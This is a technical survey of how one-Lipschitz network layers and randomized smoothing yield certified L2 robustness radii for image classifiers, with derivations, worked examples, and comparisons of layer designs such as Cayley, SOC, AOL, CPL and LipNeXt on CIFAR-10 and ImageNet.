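# One-Lipschitz Networks and Randomized Smoothing as Sources of L2 Robustness Certificates

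## What does an L2 certificate promise, and how does a Lipschitz bound give one?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to those values, chosen so that the classifier returns a different label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched around correctly classified images for the nearest image that a deep network would label differently. For every network and every image they tried, they found one that a person could hardly tell from the original. On AlexNet, an early network for sorting photographs into a thousand classes, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels.

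Many defences followed, and better attacks broke a good number of them. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) divide defences into empirical ones, which seem to resist the known attacks, and certified ones, which come with a proof of robustness. For a given image, the proof gives a certificate, which is a radius within which no perturbation can change the predicted label. One way to get certificates is to build the network so that its output cannot change by more than its input does. Another is randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the image.

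### What the certificate covers

A 32×32 colour image is a list x of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is a list of the same size, and its L2 length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The threat model, meaning the set of moves open to the attacker, allows any δ with ‖δ‖ at most ε. The images x + δ that the attacker can reach form the L2 ball of radius ε around x. A certificate at radius ε covers every point in this ball, so it holds even if the attacker knows every weight in the network and has unlimited computing time.

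In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) distinguish robustness from certifiability. A classifier is robust at x if its label stays the same throughout the ball, and certifiable if a computation on the deployed model can establish a radius for which this holds. A network trained on heavily distorted images may be hard to fool without being certifiable. A linear classifier is certifiable because the distance from x to its decision boundary, the surface where the label flips, is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, but that distance may be tiny.

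A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. If a network labels a cat "dog" with a large certified radius, it will also label every image within that radius "dog". Certifying correctness would require the true label at the moment of use, which no method has. Researchers therefore score models by certified accuracy at a radius ε, which is the share of test images that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at ε. Papers also call this certified or verified robust accuracy (CRA or VRA). Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, and 60 of those 80 have a certified radius of at least ε. Its clean accuracy, measured on unperturbed images, is 80%, and its certified accuracy at ε is 60%.

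Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because some images may be safe throughout the ball even though the method fails to prove it. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound, because the attack may miss perturbations that cause misclassification.

### How large is a radius?

Papers on small images usually quote radii as fractions of 255, such as 36/255 (about 0.141), while papers on large images tend to use decimals in the same unit, such as 0.5 or 1.0. Cohen and colleagues explain that a radius of 1.0 allows one pixel value to change by the full 255 levels, ten by 80 each, 100 by 25 each, or 1,000 by 8 each.

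If the attacker spreads the change evenly, a perturbation of a given length changes each coordinate less in a higher-resolution image. A 32×32 colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 coordinates. The square root of 3,072 is about 55.4, so a perturbation of length 36/255 has a root-mean-square average of 36/55.4, or about 0.65, levels per coordinate. A 224×224 colour image from ImageNet, the standard collection of large photographs, has 150,528 coordinates, with a square root of about 388. A perturbation of length 1.0, or 255/255, therefore averages 255/388, again about 0.65 levels. A radius of 1.0 on ImageNet thus allows about as much change per coordinate as 36/255 on CIFAR-10, while a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 would allow about seven times as much.

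The certified balls are small. Brightening a 224×224 picture uniformly by ten levels moves it an L2 distance of about 15, far outside any radius mentioned above, though people would easily give it the same label. An L2 certificate covers every change inside the ball, including the worst case, but gives no assurance about ordinary changes that fall outside it.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

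Checking the infinitely many points in a ball one by one is impossible, and for common networks the exact yes-or-no question is NP-complete, which in practice means that the cost can explode with the size of the network. A bound on how fast the network's output can change avoids the search. Before it picks a label, a classifier computes a vector of scores F(x), one per class, and then takes the class with the highest score. The function F has Lipschitz bound L if

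‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant of F, the largest factor by which F can enlarge the distance between two inputs. For a linear map x ↦ Wx, this constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖, which is the largest singular value of W and the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5 has spectral norm 3, although it shrinks vectors along its second axis.

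Let y be the top class at x, and let the margin M be the highest score minus the second highest. Then no perturbation shorter than M/(√2·L) can change the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove a version of this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*.

Take any rival class j. Let a be the amount by which the perturbation δ changes the score of y, and b the amount by which it changes the score of j. The gap between the two scores was at least M, so after the perturbation it is at least

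M + a − b ≥ M − (|a| + |b|).

The numbers a and b are two entries of the vector F(x + δ) − F(x), whose length is at most L‖δ‖, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². For any two numbers, (|a| + |b|)² is at most 2(a² + b²), with equality when |a| = |b|. So |a| + |b| is at most √2·L·‖δ‖, and the new gap is at least M − √2·L·‖δ‖, which is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is below M/(√2·L). Class y therefore still scores higher than class j and, since j was arbitrary, higher than every other class.

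The factor of √2 is the most that the gap between the top score and a rival can shrink when the score vector moves a distance of 1. Lowering only the top score by 1 closes the gap by 1. Lowering the top score by 0.707 and raising the rival by 0.707 is also a movement of length 1, but it closes the gap by 1.414. Bounding each score separately, as if both could move the full distance at once, would give a factor of 2 and a needlessly small radius.

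For example, suppose a one-Lipschitz network (L = 1) gives an image two highest scores of 0.9 and 0.5. The margin is 0.4, so the certified radius is 0.4/1.414 = 0.283, or about 72/255. The smallest change that ties the two scores moves each by 0.2, to 0.7, and has length 0.283. If the predicted label is correct, the image counts towards certified accuracy at 36/255 and 72/255, but not at 108/255.

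Computing the radius takes one pass through the network per image, because L is the same for every image and is computed only once. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and it equals that distance only if the margin shrinks at the fastest rate L allows all the way there.

A small refinement is possible when the last layer is linear. Tsuzuku and colleagues replace √2·L with the Lipschitz bound of the earlier layers times ‖w_y − w_j‖, where w_y and w_j are the rows of the last weight matrix for the two classes. If L is the earlier layers' bound times the last matrix's spectral norm, the refined radius is never smaller, because ‖w_y − w_j‖ is at most √2 times that norm.

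### Why an ordinary network gets nothing from this

Every network made of standard feed-forward layers has some finite Lipschitz constant. (Attention layers, the core of transformers, are an exception.) The difficulty is to know it. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, as Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, note, so people fall back on a bound that is easy to get: layer constants multiply. If f enlarges distances by at most L₁ and g by at most L₂, then

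‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖x − x′‖.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer Wx + b is the spectral norm of W, since the bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from another. The usual activation, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and never increases the distance between two inputs, so its constant is 1. For a plain stack of such layers, L is at most the product of the spectral norms.

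The product grows very fast. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds for the eight weight layers of AlexNet. They run from 2.75 to 11, none of them alarming on its own, and they multiply to about 790,000. With that L, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of about 0.000009, hundreds of times smaller than a change of one brightness level in a single coordinate. Deeper networks fare far worse:

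- For ResNet50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude between the product bound and the steepest slope they measured on real images. Before any training the bound already stood at about 10²⁷.
- For the smaller ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, reports weight norms that often climb well above 1 as training proceeds, and a product of around 10⁵⁰. Normalization layers, which rescale the signal between weight layers, contribute a factor of roughly 10⁻²⁵. If the two figures simply multiply, 10²⁵ is still left.

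The product of the layers' spectral norms is a loose bound partly because it takes the largest possible stretch at every layer. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next halves the first and doubles the second. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4, yet together they leave every vector unchanged. Ten such pairs have a product bound of about a million and a true Lipschitz constant of 1. In a real network too, the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) describes a method that gives tighter bounds using semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimization, and the limits on the slope of the activations. It requires too much computation for the deep and wide networks used in practice, and variants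 that require less give up some of the tightness.

Even an exact value of L would give an ordinary network only a small certified radius, because its outputs really do change quickly with the input. Brau and colleagues plot how the margin changes around one CIFAR-10 image. A plainly trained ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image, yet its decision boundary is only about 0.07 away. A one-Lipschitz model has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, although its margin, by the formula above, is only about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's. These distances may understate the difference between the models, since the ResNet's label does change at a point 0.07 away, while 0.24 is a distance within which the one-Lipschitz model's label provably cannot change.

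The inequality also gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. A margin of 10.2 that vanishes within 0.07 implies a constant of at least 10.2/(1.414 × 0.07), or about 103. So no method of computing the ResNet's constant could certify a radius above 0.07 for this image. A large margin alone means little, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both M and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. These numbers come from one image and are only an illustration, but the argument doesn't depend on the image.

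A certified radius can be small because the bound is loose or because the network is steep, and the share of the loss due to each varies. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured both on a small, ordinarily trained network. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation that an attack needed was 0.97, about 80 times larger. They attribute a factor of roughly 40 to the gap between their upper bound and the steepest slope they could find anywhere, so the loose bound accounted for most of the loss in this network. They then trained the same network with L in the objective, which required it to keep its margins large relative to its Lipschitz bound. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, and the typical gap between certificate and attack fell to a factor of 1.72.

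The bound thus becomes informative once training takes it into account. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports the same effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network trained against its own upper bound reached a slope equal to 83% of that bound.

One-Lipschitz networks are built so that every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The product of these constants is then also at most 1, however deep the network, and the certified radius is M/√2. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, has an ordinary classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label, without constraining the classifier's own Lipschitz constant. The larger the share of copies that get that label, the larger the L2 radius within which the label cannot change, though a finite number of copies can establish this only with high probability.

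## How are layers built so that they cannot enlarge a perturbation?

The simplest way to give a linear layer a Lipschitz constant of 1 is spectral normalization, which divides the weight matrix by its spectral norm. A network of such layers has a valid certificate of M/√2, but it tends to be small because each normalized layer shrinks every direction that the original matrix stretched less than the maximum. Suppose one layer keeps the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 1, yet together they halve every vector. After ten such pairs, a change in the input is about a thousand times smaller at the output. The scores then hardly differ between images and the margin M is tiny, but the certificate is still calculated with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

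Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, describe this effect in deep networks. The layers' directions of greatest stretch rarely line up, so the spread of the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The gradients used in training shrink too, because computing an early layer's gradient involves multiplying a gradient vector by the transpose of each later weight matrix, and a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values. After many layers, little of the gradient may be left.

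An orthogonal layer has neither problem. If WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix, then ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖² for every x, so the layer preserves the length of every input and all its singular values are 1. Products of orthogonal matrices are also orthogonal, so in a stack of such matrices the product bound of 1 is exact at any depth, and gradients keep their length during backpropagation.

A classifier that turns 3,072 pixel values into ten scores has to reduce the number of coordinates, and a layer that does this can't preserve every length. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses semi-orthogonal matrices for such layers. The rows of each matrix are orthonormal, meaning at right angles to each other and of length 1. The layer preserves the length of vectors in the span of its rows and shortens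 all others.

### Activations that keep the length

ReLU is one-Lipschitz but discards information. It turns (−3, 1) into (0, 1), and no gradient flows back through the first coordinate. Lipschitz networks mostly use MaxMin instead, which takes the coordinates in pairs and puts the larger one first, so (−3, 1) becomes (1, −3). This only reorders the numbers, so the vector keeps its length. The gradient is reordered in reverse and keeps its length too. MaxMin is GroupSort, from a 2019 paper by Anil, Lucas and Grosse, with the coordinates sorted in groups of two; GroupSort can also sort larger groups. Lai and colleagues note that MaxMin does better than ReLU in practice and attribute this to its preserving the gradient's length.

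MaxMin preserves the length of every vector but not every distance between two vectors. For example, it sends (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same point. Some distances must shrink, because a map that preserves all distances is a linear map plus a constant, and a network made only of such maps would be a linear classifier.

### Formulas for orthogonal matrices

A weight matrix that starts out orthogonal doesn't stay orthogonal under ordinary gradient descent. Parseval Networks (2017) add a penalty to the loss that grows with the distance between WᵀW and I. Because training minimizes this penalty together with the classification loss, the weights end up near orthogonal but are not guaranteed to be exactly orthogonal.

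Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step on this penalty alone, with the right step size, is a known orthogonalization algorithm:

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Each step of the iteration changes a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 1 stays at 1, while one of 0.382 rises to 0.545, 0.737, 0.905, 0.987 and 0.9997 over five steps. BCOP, an early orthogonal convolution from 2019, runs this iteration inside the layer. It builds each k × k convolution from 2k − 1 smaller ones, each of which needs its own orthogonalization.

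Later methods mostly store a free matrix θ and compute the orthogonal matrix W from it by a fixed formula. The optimizer can change θ however it likes, since every θ gives an orthogonal W (a few formulas require θ to have full rank), and the gradients pass through the formula back to θ. The main formulas are:

- The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter applied to convolutions in 2021. Let A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Then W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ is orthogonal, because transposing swaps I − A with I + A and the two commute, so everything in WᵀW cancels. If A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by 53 degrees. Each use of the formula requires a matrix inversion.
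- The skew-symmetric exponential, in the Skew Orthogonal Convolution (SOC) of Singla and Feizi (2021). Here W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, with A as before. The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. The same A now gives a rotation by half a radian, or 29 degrees. In practice the layer adds up only a few terms, so W is slightly off orthogonal.
- Layer-wise Orthogonal Training (LOT), from 2022, with W = (θθᵀ)^(−1/2) θ. This leaves the singular directions of θ alone and sets every singular value to 1, which gives the orthogonal matrix nearest to θ. LOT approximates the inverse square root with Newton's method, another iteration.
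- The Cholesky method, from 2024, for dense layers. It factors θᵀθ into LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular, and sets W = θ(Lᵀ)⁻¹. Then WᵀW = L⁻¹(LLᵀ)(Lᵀ)⁻¹ = I. The result is what the textbook Gram–Schmidt procedure gives when it straightens the columns of θ one after another.
- The block reflector (BRO) of Lai and colleagues, with W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V is a tall matrix of free parameters.

The same parameters can produce different layers. If θ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), LOT returns a rotation by 27 degrees and the Cholesky method returns the identity.

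The block reflector reverses every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves vectors at right angles to that span unchanged. For example, if V = (1, 2)ᵀ, then W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). The formula requires no iteration, and the matrix it inverts has only as many rows as V has columns. V must have fewer columns than rows, since a square V of full rank would always give W = −I.

A single block reflector is always symmetric, so it can't represent some orthogonal matrices, including the 53-degree rotation above. But two reflections in a row can make a rotation, and Lai and colleagues find that deep networks of block reflectors do as well as networks of LOT or SOC layers.

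### From matrices to convolutions

Most image networks consist largely of convolutions, which slide a small kernel of weights, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image. A convolution is a linear map, and with 64 channels at 32 × 32 pixels, its full matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or over four billion entries. Making the kernel orthogonal doesn't make this matrix orthogonal, because neighbouring windows share pixels.

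Trockman and Kolter avoided this problem by using the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites each channel as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The transform, suitably scaled, preserves length. In a circular convolution, the window wraps around the edges of the image. Such a convolution multiplies the vector of channel values at each frequency by a separate small complex matrix, with one row and one column per channel. The convolution is orthogonal exactly when each of these matrices is unitary, the complex version of orthogonal.

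So the layer transforms the image and the kernel, applies one of the formulas above to the small matrix at each frequency, multiplies the result by the transformed image, and transforms back. In the example, 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64 replace one with 65,536 rows. Because pixel values are real numbers, half of the frequencies mirror the other half, so an efficient implementation computes only one half.

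Brau and colleagues explain that the orthogonalized kernel covers the whole image even if the original was 3 × 3, so it takes less computation to stay in the Fourier domain, with one forward and one inverse transform per layer. The network must also compute these transforms at test time, although it can store the orthogonalized matrices after training.

Wrapping also mixes the left edge of an image with its right edge. To limit this, Lai and colleagues pad the image with zeros before the convolution and, on the smaller datasets, crop the result afterwards. Cropping cannot increase a vector's L2 norm, so the bound still holds, though the norm shrinks slightly.

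SOC computes each term of the exponential by applying a skew-symmetric convolution to the previous one, without a Fourier transform. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) report in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* that this takes 6 to 12 convolutions per layer. Because the series is computed on each input, the network can't store a finished kernel and must repeat these convolutions for every image it classifies.

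### Almost-orthogonal layers

Prach and Lampert gave up exact orthogonality for a formula that takes one line. Their almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) rescales the columns of a free matrix P. It divides column i by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of PᵀP. As a formula, the weight matrix is W = PD, where D is diagonal with entries

Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

The spectral norm of PD is at most 1. For any vector v, let w = Dv and let mᵢⱼ be the entries of PᵀP. Then ‖PDv‖² is the sum of mᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ over all i and j. Since 2|wᵢwⱼ| ≤ wᵢ² + wⱼ² and PᵀP is symmetric, this sum is at most the sum over i of (Σⱼ|mᵢⱼ|)wᵢ². Each wᵢ² equals vᵢ² divided by Σⱼ|mᵢⱼ|, so this upper bound equals ‖v‖².

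For example, let P have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Its singular values are 1.618 and 0.618. PᵀP has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), with row sums 2 and 3, so AOL divides the first column of P by 1.414 and the second by 1.732. The rescaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0.408. Dividing P by its spectral norm would give 1 and 0.382, so AOL shrinks the smaller singular value slightly less.

The exponent has to be −1/2. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) prints it as −1, which would allow the layer to enlarge a perturbation. For example, if P is 0.1 times the identity, an exponent of −1/2 gives the identity, while −1 gives a matrix that multiplies every vector by 10.

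When the columns of P are orthogonal, PᵀP is diagonal, so AOL rescales each column to length 1 and the columns of W are orthonormal. Other matrices produce smaller outputs, which makes it harder for the network to reach a large margin. According to Prach and Lampert, training therefore drifts towards orthogonal matrices without any step that enforces orthogonality. Araujo and colleagues prove that, among the column rescalings that this kind of row-sum argument can justify, AOL's choice brings W closest to orthogonal.

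Row sums can be larger than necessary, though, which makes AOL shrink the matrix too much. If a matrix has three columns of length 1 whose inner products are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.4, AOL rescales it to a spectral norm of 0.88, so it shortens every input by at least 12%. Araujo and colleagues suggest a better rescaling that avoids the row-sum argument, but finding it requires solving an optimization problem that is impractical for large layers.

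For convolutions, AOL computes one scaling factor per input channel from the kernel alone, so the amount of computation needed for rescaling doesn't depend on the image size. After training, the factors merge into the weights, and the layer takes no more computation to run than an ordinary convolution.

### Residual layers

A residual layer outputs x + g(x), its input plus a correction. Gradients can pass directly back through the sum, which makes very deep networks trainable. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the general bound for the sum is 1 + K, which is above 1 unless g is constant. A one-Lipschitz residual layer therefore needs a correction that never moves two points farther apart when it is added to them.

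Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, found one by thinking of a layer as a step downhill on a convex surface. If two points each take a gradient step on such a surface, and the step isn't too long for the surface's curvature, they end up no farther apart than they began. The resulting convex potential layer (CPL) is

h(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) · W σ(Wᵀx + b),

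where σ is ReLU. In one dimension, with W = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. With a plus sign it would have slope 3 for positive x.

Araujo and colleagues generalized the layer to h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b), where T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries tᵢ. They require that ‖Wv‖² ≤ Σ tᵢvᵢ² for every vector v, and prove that h is then one-Lipschitz. The proof is short. Take two inputs that differ by Δ, and let d = WᵀΔ be the difference between them just before the activation and s the difference just after it. ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so each sᵢ lies between 0 and dᵢ, and dᵢsᵢ ≥ sᵢ². The outputs differ by Δ − 2WT⁻¹s, whose squared length is

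‖Δ‖² − 4 Σ dᵢsᵢ/tᵢ + 4‖WT⁻¹s‖².

The condition on T, applied to v = T⁻¹s, shows that the last term is at most 4 Σ sᵢ²/tᵢ. The middle term subtracts at least that much, so the outputs are no farther apart than the inputs. The argument requires an activation that acts on each coordinate separately with a slope between 0 and 1. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid qualify but GroupSort doesn't, which is why these layers use ReLU even though networks of orthogonal layers don't.

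The same condition on T covers several of the layers above. Setting every tᵢ to ‖W‖² gives CPL, and setting them to AOL's row sums gives a residual version of AOL. The authors' own SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), where SDP stands for semidefinite programming, learns one extra positive number qᵢ per column and uses

tᵢ = Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ · qⱼ/qᵢ.

If W is again the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and r = q₂/q₁, then the two entries are 1 + r and 2 + 1/r. At r = 1, they are AOL's row sums, 2 and 3. At r = 1.618, both equal ‖W‖² = 2.618, and the layer is CPL. Training can produce either layer or one in between.

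Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer (2023) also includes the activation, placing it between two weight matrices. Brau and colleagues give the simplified form f(x) = Aᵀσ(Bx + b), where A and B are parts of a single matrix produced by an extended Cayley transform. That matrix has orthonormal rows, so neither A nor B can enlarge a vector.

Residual layers guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but the actual constant may be lower. Meunier and colleagues suspect that the constant of their networks is well below 1, in which case the certificates would understate the networks' robustness. Their CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. Their smallest CPL network and a 10-layer SOC network have nearly the same certified accuracy at radius 36/255, 62.3% and 62.0%, but CPL's accuracy is more than 10 percentage points higher under a standard gradient attack with perturbations of length 0.8.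 The attack used only ten steps, so a stronger one might narrow the gap.

### LiResNet: a residual layer with a free constant

For residual layers, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, instead let the Lipschitz constant vary, measured it, and relied on the training loss to limit it, as *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* had done for plain networks. This works only if the measurement is accurate, and the simple bound 1 + K is not accurate for an ordinary residual layer. It is exact only if the correction points in the same direction as the input where the layer stretches most, but two vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. If the correction is perpendicular to the input and equally long, their sum is 1.414 times as long as the input, while the bound allows for 2 times. Over twelve such layers, the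 bound reaches 4,096 when the true factor is 64.

Each block of LiResNet computes x + Conv(x), with no activation inside the correction Conv(x). The block is therefore linear, and it equals a single convolution whose kernel is the original with 1 added at the centre of each channel's connection to itself. The power method estimates this convolution's spectral norm by repeatedly applying the map and its transpose to a vector until the vector settles on the direction of greatest stretch. LiResNet applies MaxMin activations between the blocks.

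Hu and colleagues argue that a residual block that amounts to one convolution still trains differently from a plain convolution, because the identity is present from the start and carries the gradient. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they found that LiResNet's certified accuracy improved with depth, while that of networks built from BCOP, SOC and Cayley layers did not.

LiResNet as a whole is not strictly one-Lipschitz, so its certificate divides the margin by the Lipschitz constant its layers have after training. The certificate therefore depends on the power method having converged. CPL relies on the same method to estimate ‖W‖. Meunier and colleagues run one iteration per training step, since the weights change slowly, and 100 iterations before certifying.

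### LipNeXt: staying orthogonal throughout training

The formulas that turn θ into an orthogonal matrix run at every training step, and gradients have to pass back through them. LipNeXt has no θ and instead updates the orthogonal weight matrix X directly. A plain gradient step X − ηG, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to X and η is the learning rate, would not keep X orthogonal. LipNeXt therefore uses only the part of the gradient tangent to the set of orthogonal matrices, which depends on the skew-symmetric matrix A = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX), and replaces X by X·exp(−ηA). As in SOC, the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new X is the product of two orthogonal matrices and is therefore orthogonal.

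SOC exponentiates its whole parameter matrix, whereas LipNeXt exponentiates one small update, which needs far fewer terms. When the update's norm is below 0.05, LipNeXt stops after the squared term, and the first term it omits has a norm of at most 0.00002. Larger updates get one or two more terms, and updates with a norm of 1 or more get the full exponential. The small errors still add up over thousands of steps, so the optimizer resets all singular values to 1 at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data). When Hu and colleagues left out this reset for a CIFAR-10 model, its certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

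Brau and colleagues know of no way to take such steps on a convolution kernel directly, and LipNeXt avoids the problem by having no convolutions. To let neighbouring pixels interact, it shifts one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the remaining three quarters in place. A shift with wrap-around only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length. The full block is

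z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(x + p)) + b),

where S is the shift, M and R are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels, and p is a learned offset for each position that tells the network where in the image it is. Without S, the product RᵀR would cancel. On CIFAR-10, removing the shift cut clean accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel also hurt, with clean accuracy at 79.0%, perhaps because no channel then keeps a record of where a feature was.

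LipNeXt's activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fixed share β of the channels and passes the rest through unchanged. With β = 0.5, it can reproduce MaxMin, because the orthogonal matrices on either side can supply the rotations this requires. Rotating a pair (a, b) by 45 degrees gives (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back then gives the larger of a and b, followed by the smaller. With β = 0.75, the model reached a certified accuracy of 73.2% at 36/255, slightly above the 72.7% it reached with MaxMin.

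Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. Under the theorem, such a convolution with wrap-around preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. The theorem is false as stated. On a ring of four pixels, the kernel (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 also preserves length. Its squared entries sum to 1, and it is orthogonal to its copies shifted by one, two or three pixels, so the four positions form an orthogonal matrix. The error is in the last step of the proof, which assumes that two sides of an inequality are equal and concludes that all non-zero entries are the same.

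The conclusion does hold when the kernel is small relative to the image. Suppose a kernel on a ring of more than 2m pixels has at least two non-zero entries, with the first and last of them m pixels apart. A copy shifted by m pixels overlaps the original at exactly one pixel, where the copy's first non-zero entry meets the original's last. The product of these entries isn't zero, so the two copies aren't at right angles and the convolution can't be orthogonal. The same argument works in two dimensions and covers 3 × 3 kernels on any image of at least 5 × 5 pixels. The flaw in the theorem therefore doesn't affect the design of LipNeXt, whose shifts preserve length in any case.

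The design alternates between mixing positions and mixing channels, as transformers do, but it omits attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its slope grows without limit as the input grows. Researchers have proposed substitutes with a finite constant, but Hu and colleagues found none that certified competitively in their experiments for LiResNet.

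### What the layers cost to train

For c channels on an s × s image, Lai and colleagues estimate that the Cayley transform takes on the order of s²c³ multiplications per training step to produce its matrices. LOT takes 4t times as many, where t is the number of Newton steps, so with ten steps it takes 40 times as many. BRO takes a fraction of the Cayley number that depends on how many columns V has. These counts exclude the convolution itself. LOT must also keep its intermediate matrices in memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 pictures in 200 classes, it ran out of memory at two of the three network sizes that Lai and colleagues tried, while SOC and BRO fitted at all three.

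Araujo and colleagues list training times per epoch on CIFAR-10:

| Layer | Parameters (millions) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| SLL, small | 41 | 20 |
| Cayley | 21 | 30 |
| SOC, 20 layers | 27 | 52 |
| AOL | 136 | 64 |
| SLL, extra large | 236 | 105 |
| CPL, extra large | 236 | 163 |

The rescaling methods handle several times as many parameters as the orthogonal ones in the same time. The exact ratios are less certain because the Cayley, SOC and CPL times match those Meunier and colleagues published earlier, so they may have been measured on different hardware.

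LipNeXt scales to much larger models. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, Hu and colleagues measured 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch for a LipNeXt model with a billion parameters. BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from block reflectors, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters, and a LiResNet with 51 million took 5.3 minutes. Part of LipNeXt's advantage comes from training with 16-bit numbers. LiResNet sometimes overflows in that format and needs 32 bits, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision.

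### How much the choice of layer matters

Comparing layers requires networks with the same loss function, size and training schedule, and the largest published CPL and AOL networks differ in all three. On CIFAR-10, the CPL network has a clean accuracy of 78.5% and a certified accuracy of 33.0% at radius 108/255, while the AOL network has 71.6% and 49.0%. The loss alone could account for some of this difference, because it can trade clean accuracy for larger margins.

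*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau, Buttazzo and Lampert, 2024) measures the memory use, speed and certified accuracy of the main constructions. Brau and colleagues, whose own paper shares an author with it, cite it as evidence that the residual term in CPL and SLL improves performance. They still decline to rank the layers. They argue that the best choice depends on the available memory and computing time, the architecture and the radius to be certified.

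In a later comparison, Lai and colleagues trained the LiResNet architecture on CIFAR-10 plus four million generated images, using the same loss each time and changing only the convolutional layers in the main part of the network. In the table, "Penalized" means LiResNet's own blocks.

| Layer | Layers in the main part | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
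| BRO | 12 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| Penalized | 12 | 86.7 | 78.1 | 54.2 |
| Cayley | 6 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 54.3 |
| SOC | 12 | 86.6 | 78.2 | 54.1 |
| LOT | 2 | 85.7 | 76.4 | 52.2 |
| SLL | 12 | 85.6 | 76.8 | 53.3 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 85.4 | 76.6 | 53.3 |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy ranges only from 85.4% to 87.2% across the layers, and certified accuracy varies by about two percentage points at each radius. BRO, the authors' own layer, leads narrowly. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy of 87% has a standard error of about 0.3 points, and a lead of half a point is weak evidence that a layer is better. On CIFAR-100, BRO again leads in clean accuracy, but at radius 108/255 SOC certifies 27.8% of the images and BRO 27.2%.

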